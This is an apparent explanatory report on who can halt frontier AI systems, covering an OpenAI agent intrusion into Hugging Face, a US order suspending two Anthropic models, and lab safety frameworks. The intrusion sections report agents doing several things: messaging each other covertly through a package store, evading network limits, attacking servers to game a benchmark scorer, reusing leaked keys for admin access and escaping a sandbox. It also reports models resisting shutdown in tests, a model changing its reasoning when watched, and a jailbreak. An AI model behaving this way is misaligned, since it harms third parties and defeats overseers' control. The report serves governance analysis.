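# Who may stop frontier AI: whether the brake should be shared, licensed or held by one party

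## What it means to stop a frontier AI system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models by processing enormous amounts of data on specialised chips. Training produces a very long list of numbers called the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which engineers call inference. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own guarded servers and sell access to the outputs. Others publish the weights, and the developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

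An agent is a model with tools. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the term for systems that can plan and carry out complicated tasks largely by themselves because they have direct access to tools such as file systems, browsers and outside services. An agent can delete a file, for example, while a chatbot can only explain how. An ordinary computer program passes the model's instructions to the tools and returns the results. That program and the model often run on different companies' machines, which makes agents awkward to stop.

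Public argument about halting AI mostly uses the phrase "kill switch". According to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC in September 2026 that most AI labs have some way of shutting their systems down and that the law may need to require one. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. But Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained in October that it was still unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. This section starts with what the switch would shut off, because that limits who could use it.

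### What a brake can act on

A brake, or a stop, is any measure that halts or slows the training, release, use or operation of an AI system. People who agree that some AI should be stopped can have different measures in mind.

A developer can stop a training run, as OpenAI did on July 25, 2026 with an internal research model. Copies saved earlier in the run remain usable unless someone restricts access to them. A developer can also delay a release. OpenAI was delaying its Astra model in August while it re-examined its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such a delay keeps a model from the public but need not affect its use inside the company. Once a model is on sale, a developer can cut off its users, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June after an order from the US government.

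A running agent is harder to stop, because it may have jobs in progress on other people's computers. Some proposals don't target a particular system. The AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July wanted a way to slow automated AI development across the whole field. Perez points out that proposals about pace don't settle how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

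### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Almost every problem that makes a frontier AI system hard to stop occurred in the following two weeks.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off, inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. The prototype did most of what followed, so a brake that applied only to releases would not have covered it. Some of the tasks may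 have had no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198.

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, although they were not supposed to communicate. By the end of the month, some had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team at OpenAI saw instances of both. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run, according to its technical report. A week later, the agents' traffic made the store stop working entirely. OpenAI took it offline and repaired it, wiping the message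 board in the process without understanding its importance, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

By July 8 the agents had a new board. The best counts of activity on it come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to join the attack on Hugging Face.

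*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) excerpts a timeline of about 17,600 attacker actions from July 9 to 13, which Hugging Face later recovered. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. Hugging Face believed the attack was an attempt to steal the test answers. METR's investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

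Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the intrusion. Its detection software, which uses language models to sift security signals, flagged the compromise. Its staff then closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. To analyse the attack logs, they first tried commercially hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender's attack logs from an attacker's. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these models were Anthropic's. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own hardware. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know whose model was behind it.

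Neither did OpenAI. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity on its own network led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 the two companies compared stolen credentials and found a match. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told.

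So the party able to stop a system may not be its maker, though Hugging Face only removed the agents from its own machines and had no means of switching them off. Chance may also have helped. METR found that large batches of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons it could not establish, and the attack wound down afterwards. Meanwhile, agents continued to operate inside OpenAI's network from July 13 to 19 and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Only OpenAI could stop them. It began halting the ExploitGym runs after the July 19 alert. By July 23 it believed it had shut down the prototype's family of models and locked their weights, and on July 25 it ended all training and inference of the prototype. On July 29 it shut down one more copy from the same family that it had missed.

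### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, thinks talk of switches and buttons hides an institutional problem, which he divides into four parts. Technical affordances concern what can be stopped, at what point, how quickly and with what collateral harm. Interruption authority concerns who may order a stop, and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers concern what evidence is enough to order one. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts when people disagree.

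Stop capacity, the technical ability to carry out a stop, is separate in practice from stop authority, the recognised right to order one. On June 27 OpenAI had the capacity to end the test run, and it had staff on call whose job included advising on whether to do so. They had evidence and had traced it to the right evaluation. But they had no settled view of how much evidence should end a run, and perhaps did not know what colleagues had learned from watching agents use the message board in May. OpenAI writes that even at the July 5 outage, the leaders responsible for the response were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' messages. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

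All four were easier for Hugging Face. It owned the machines and needed nobody's permission, and an intruder on a production server is reason enough to act, no matter who sent it.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* describes a system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pauses the work if the problem isn't resolved. This seems sensible, if it works, because the decision no longer depends on a tired person on call. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November. He alleges that another agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on September 20, and that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked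 Hugging Face*). No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major lab has identified (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

### Where a running agent can be halted

For agents, there are at least six things that can be stopped. Perez lists six sites where someone could intervene, and a halt at any one of them would not reach everything. In the table, the deployer is the business or person that puts the agent to work.

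| Site of the halt | Who usually controls it | What the halt leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as it generates output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| The interfaces through which the program reaches tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry, pick another tool or find another route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program can start again elsewhere, and the model stays available to other callers |
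| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps going, with requests to its tools already sent |
| The chips underneath the model's servers | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use: today's export controls govern who acquires chips, not what they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may destroy the logs |

Suppose a firm rents a model from one company, runs its agent on a second company's cloud, and lets the agent place orders with suppliers. If the model's provider stops serving the model, the orders already placed still stand. If the cloud operator shuts down the server, the firm, or possibly the agent's own program, can restart the agent elsewhere. Ending the activity may require two or three parties to act together, and they may have no contract with one another and no agreed order in which to act.

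Perez notes that the July incident added a site that was not on the list, the channel the agents used to communicate. OpenAI cut that channel twice. It first did so early in July, more or less by accident, while repairing the package store. It then restarted its cyber tests, and within about a day agents in the new runs had set up another board. On July 20 it disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages, and this time it also targeted the evaluation itself and the agents' network access.

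Stopping an agent, wherever the stop is applied, does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages or making payments. On July 19, in a separate test, a different OpenAI model came across security keys that agents in the earlier runs had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed those keys.

The system may also resist being stopped, as some models have in controlled tests. Perez concludes that a stop should rely on permissions and outside controls that work without the agent's cooperation, which favours intervening at the sites furthest from the model. Interventions there are also the least selective, since cutting the power to a data centre stops every other customer's work as well.

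### Design, trigger and proof

If the power to stop a system is already spread across companies, sharing the brake may seem natural. "Sharing the brake" can refer to three separate choices, and treating them as one causes much confusion. The first is to share the brake's design, so that others can build, inspect or improve it. The second is to share the right to use it. The third is to share the means of checking that someone used it and that the system stopped.

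A proposed brake for AI chips shows that a design can be public while a single party holds the trigger. Perez cites a 2024 paper by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, of the Center for a New American Security, which proposes "operating licences" for chips. Each chip would contain a security module requiring a licence key that someone has to renew at intervals. Without the renewal, the chip would no longer work fully. In a later paper, James Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the occasional authorisation. Anyone can read these papers, and an engineer in any country could look for weaknesses in the scheme or build similar chips. That would not let them switch off a chip or keep one running, because whoever issues the renewals controls the trigger.

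Perez's simplest example of a stop is the red button beside an escalator, which any passenger may press without asking permission or knowing how the brake works.

Confirming that a system has stopped is another separate task, and people tend to forget it. OpenAI itself supplied the dates on which it shut its prototype down. METR's investigators spent six days on the company's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, far more access than outsiders usually get. But the terms of the investigation excluded OpenAI's planned remediation, and the investigators were not asked to confirm that the model was off. The copy that surfaced on July 29 shows that even a system's owner can believe too early that a stop is complete. A rival company or government would want better evidence than an announcement before it halted its own systems.

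Evidence of a stop may be hard to share, because some of it is what a developer least wants to show. METR reports that OpenAI limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning METR could print and redacted some figures to protect intellectual property, even though OpenAI had invited the investigation and had already admitted the incident.

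## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, a month before OpenAI chose to shut down its own prototype, the US government issued an order that took two Anthropic models offline against the company's wishes. People on nearly every side of the debate over who may stop frontier AI now cite the order.

In April, no such power seemed to exist. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and decided to share it only with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no regulator could have required this restraint, and that no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model widely.

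### From release to restoration

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Many of the safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

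At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

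Commerce claimed the authority to order a stop but relied on Anthropic to carry it out, because it could not shut the models down itself. The order did not mention Americans, but they lost access because Anthropic could not restrict access more selectively.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent another letter, which lifted Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes continuing talks about extending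 access to the remaining Glasswing partners.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

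### How export law reached a chatbot

The legal route has three steps. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pieced them together in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* before the letter became public.

American export controls cover "technology" as well as physical goods. Technology here means, roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use something, so emailing the design of a controlled machine to a factory abroad can be an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these rules.

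Under the deemed-export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. If Anthropic shows controlled technology to an engineer in San Francisco who holds an Indian passport and a work visa, that counts as an export to India. The rule does not apply if the engineer is a permanent resident.

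The last step is the "is informed" letter. A new licence requirement normally goes through a published rule, with time for public comment. But under its regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also tell one company, "individually by specific notice", that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in countries such as China or Russia. The requirement takes effect immediately. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

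Together, these steps meant that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, and it had none. The letter also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

The order fits its legal grounds awkwardly because the military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered foreign persons everywhere, including citizens of close allies. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls a worldwide requirement under that rule unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry about foreign intelligence services some factual basis.

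### Whether remote use is an export

A harder legal question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a question over the internet and get an answer back. The weights stay on servers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners.

Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might control: the model's weights, its answers, and any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best, but customers never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. That could backfire, because some of those employees might be needed to fix the safeguards. The model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information necessary for, say, building hacking tools. The order seems to have chosen the third target, any use of the running model, which is the broadest and has the weakest legal basis under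 the current rules.

Much of the case against treating use as export comes from BIS itself. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that giving someone remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions remain on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would be little needed if BIS already had that power.

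The best reply on the government's side is distillation, the practice of asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If a rival can copy a model's abilities by using it enough, then use does slowly leak the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can work backwards from object code, the form a computer runs, to human-readable source code, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that if the chance of laborious copying does not make object code a controlled release, it should not make a chatbot's answers one either.

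This comparison is good, but it covers only part of the order. The object code exclusion applies to releases inside the United States, so it helps a foreign student in Boston more than the user in Toronto. For users abroad, the older cloud opinions matter more. The letter that Bloomberg published on June 16 named the two models and no particular kind of output, so it does not match the theory that each answer is an export, even though that theory would avoid much of this difficulty.

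On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order. The company dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and the judge never ruled on the order.

### Two accounts of the safeguard bypass

The two sides agree that the dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and a report of it reached the government. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

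David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave the government's version. He described the bypass as grave, enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the export order was a reluctant last resort. Lutnick's letter cited the related risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models' abilities.

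Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a handful of minor software flaws that were already known. The company later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

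Anthropic's comparison is the most specific public evidence, and neither Sacks' account nor later testimony to Congress is as detailed. Anthropic has the most to lose, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. Based on what is known, the narrower account looks more likely to be right about this bypass.

That doesn't quite make the order unreasonable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a flaw in Fable's safeguards might give the public some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for trusted defenders. An official who learned of one flaw could not be sure how much it exposed, and a short, mistaken shutdown might seem far less harmful than a wave of cyberattacks. Anthropic answers that this bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also argues that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so requiring models to be withdrawn over narrow jailbreaks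 would halt nearly all new releases.

The fix also leaves open whether the order was justified. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests, and Commerce then lifted the controls. Officials could argue that the order secured the fix, while Anthropic could argue that a fix of this size never required a worldwide shutdown.

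The government's political dispute with Anthropic makes its motives for the order harder to judge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which would be odd if those abilities alone had prompted the order. Within two weeks, though, officials had turned to OpenAI as well.

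### The delay of GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 began to come back online, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers.

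The clearance was informal. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (The Information). OpenAI released the model generally on July 9, after what Fortune (2026) describes as a green light from government leaders. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (Axios, 2026).

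OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. It is hard to tell how free the choice was. Commerce had just taken the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market, and OpenAI had nothing obvious to challenge in court because it had received a request rather than an order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

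The delay also controlled only the risk from customers' use of the model. The attack on Hugging Face, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part, began on the day of the general release, but it came from OpenAI's own tests, which the limits on who could buy the model did not cover.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

Just before this, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to rule out licensing. The order, dated June 2 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

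Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The order creates no power to refuse a release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirements.

Section 3(c) doesn't create a licensing power, but it doesn't cancel powers that agencies hold under other laws either, and Section 5 expressly preserves those. So Commerce could impose an export licence on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. The framework did not yet exist when officials approached either company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme also has gaps wherever a major developer declines to take part.

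Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, connected the two at a House hearing in July. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's path, S&P Global (2026) reports. The possibility of such limits makes the path less voluntary than the order's text suggests.

### A stop within hours, on no published standard

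The June order showed that a government can take a hosted model offline worldwide in an evening. It worked because Anthropic was subject to American law, controlled access to the only running copies, and complied. It would not have worked on an open-weight model, because a developer cannot shut off copies that others have already downloaded.

Whether the stop was warranted is still in dispute, and Kessler's testimony did little to resolve it. He said the letter had rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and had not needed the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that export licence applications involve. He said that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic reports that researchers from the centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic built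 the new safeguards in response to the letter, so the centre must have tested those afterwards, but Anthropic's summary does not give a date for the tests of the old ones. If those tests came before the letter, the centre's view is hard to reconcile with the order.

It is also unclear what rule Commerce applied. On June 18, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, contains their twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same ability, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who in the administration would decide. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary use.

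Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. The June bypass would score low on the first measure, based on Anthropic's own evidence. The scale is voluntary and is being drafted by companies whose products it would be used to judge, and Commerce would not have to follow it.

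## The developer holds the brake

In June the Commerce Department could order a halt to two Anthropic models but needed Anthropic to carry it out. In July only OpenAI could shut down the agents loose in its network. When a model's weights stay on its developer's servers, the developer has the means to stop it. The simplest arrangement would also let the developer decide when to stop it.

### Why the developer might be the right holder

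The developer usually sees the evidence first. Signs of trouble appear in training logs, internal tests and agents' written reasoning, which outsiders see only if the company shares them. OpenAI staff noticed agents getting around network restrictions in May, well before Hugging Face caught an intruder it could not identify. A developer can also halt work that nobody outside knows about, such as a half-finished training run.

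A developer can also stop its own product quickly, as Anthropic did within hours in June. It needs no court order and can act on suspicion, without proof of danger.

The developer also knows best what a halt will disrupt. Commerce's June order cut off far more users than it named, while the eventual fix was a classifier that blocked one technique. A company free to choose its own remedy might have started with the classifier.

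*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that a developer can influence its rivals by example. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. There is some evidence for it, since Sam Altman committed OpenAI to letting outside evaluators work inside the company on the same day in September that Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's position at the frontier also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that the standards Anthropic treats as the top are still far too low.

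The Hugging Face incident also weakens the argument about evidence, because it shows that a company can be the first to see a warning and still be slow to understand it. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its staff had seen in May. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every developer measure this delay.

### What the companies promise to halt

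The largest developers publish safety frameworks, voluntary documents that describe which dangers they test for and how they will respond. In October, Perez compared version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. None of the three is legally binding. In each, the company promises to delay or withhold the development or deployment of a model, but does not commit to stopping a system already in operation.

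The frameworks cover decisions to train or release a model and are little help with a decision like the one OpenAI's on-call staff faced on June 27.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

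The officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, so either of the two might be able to block a decision, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. It also has no procedure for halting a running model. Anthropic showed in June that it can do this, but it has not specified in the policy who would give the order at night, on what evidence, or what conditions would have to be met before the model ran again.

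At OpenAI, the power to stop work seems to be held at a lower level, at least for test runs. On-call staff advise on whether to halt these runs, and software can now pause them before any executive has looked at them.

Anthropic's firmest promises to delay apply to models it calls "highly capable", meaning roughly that they could automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

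For such models Anthropic promises to delay in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then hold back until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

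Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. That is probably the most dangerous case, and it may be the usual one, since Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves it free to pause or continue.

### Stops the companies have made

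In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks and used the time to tighten its security and run more safety tests. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours links the pause to Astra, a new model that turned out to be extremely good at hacking. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Both reasons may have played a part, or there may have been more than one pause. The August delay to Astra's release was a separate measure.

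According to an 80,000 Hours podcast script, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence that it was safe. It also wrote far less in its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, when researchers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it in early September. The script probably leaves out some of OpenAI's reasoning, but it suggests that a company willing to pause may also end the pause on evidence that its own testers found inconclusive.

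Anthropic's longest known delay concerned Mythos. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its lead, which was several months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal newsletter, quotes the post. Anthropic first told the public about Mythos on April 7, so outsiders could not have known about the delay for the first couple of months. A secret delay can still protect people, but it can't reassure rivals or give them a reason to slow down too.

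Anthropic announced its latest delay at the end of November, moving the start of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted the time, at least six weeks, to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt.

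Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and when its precautions are good enough to proceed. It kept selling new products, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The newsletter accepts that something changed, since Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is probably real, but outsiders cannot measure its length.

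### The holder profits from continuing

Every week that a company holds back, its competitors can win customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours expects a pause to set a company back further as AI takes over more AI research. A company that stops for a month now loses about a month of progress. If thousands of copies of a competitor's models could do all of its research, day and night, the company might lose several months of progress in the same time. OpenAI reports that its agents already put in about three days of work for each day its human researchers work.

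Companies have allowed for competitive pressure in their own rules. In 2025 OpenAI changed its framework to say that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic went further than OpenAI in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment.

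Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its policy, the company argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

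But every leading company can say the same about the others. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Many of these observers expect the company to make some effort but do nothing that would much disturb its business. The November delay is some evidence against that prediction. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. But any company can do that, and the old promise was valuable because it took away some of Anthropic's freedom to decide.

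Companies also help decide how much outside scrutiny they face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Ramos, who formerly led UNESCO's work on AI ethics, welcomes the companies' calls for a slowdown but argues that those who profit from a product should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts.

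### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's main reply, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), argues that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

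His plan combines evaluators inside each company, common standards and pace limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators are the only part Anthropic committed to on its own. They would come from outside organisations such as METR, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process.

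Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could speak directly to employees and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not cut a finding just because it was unfavourable.

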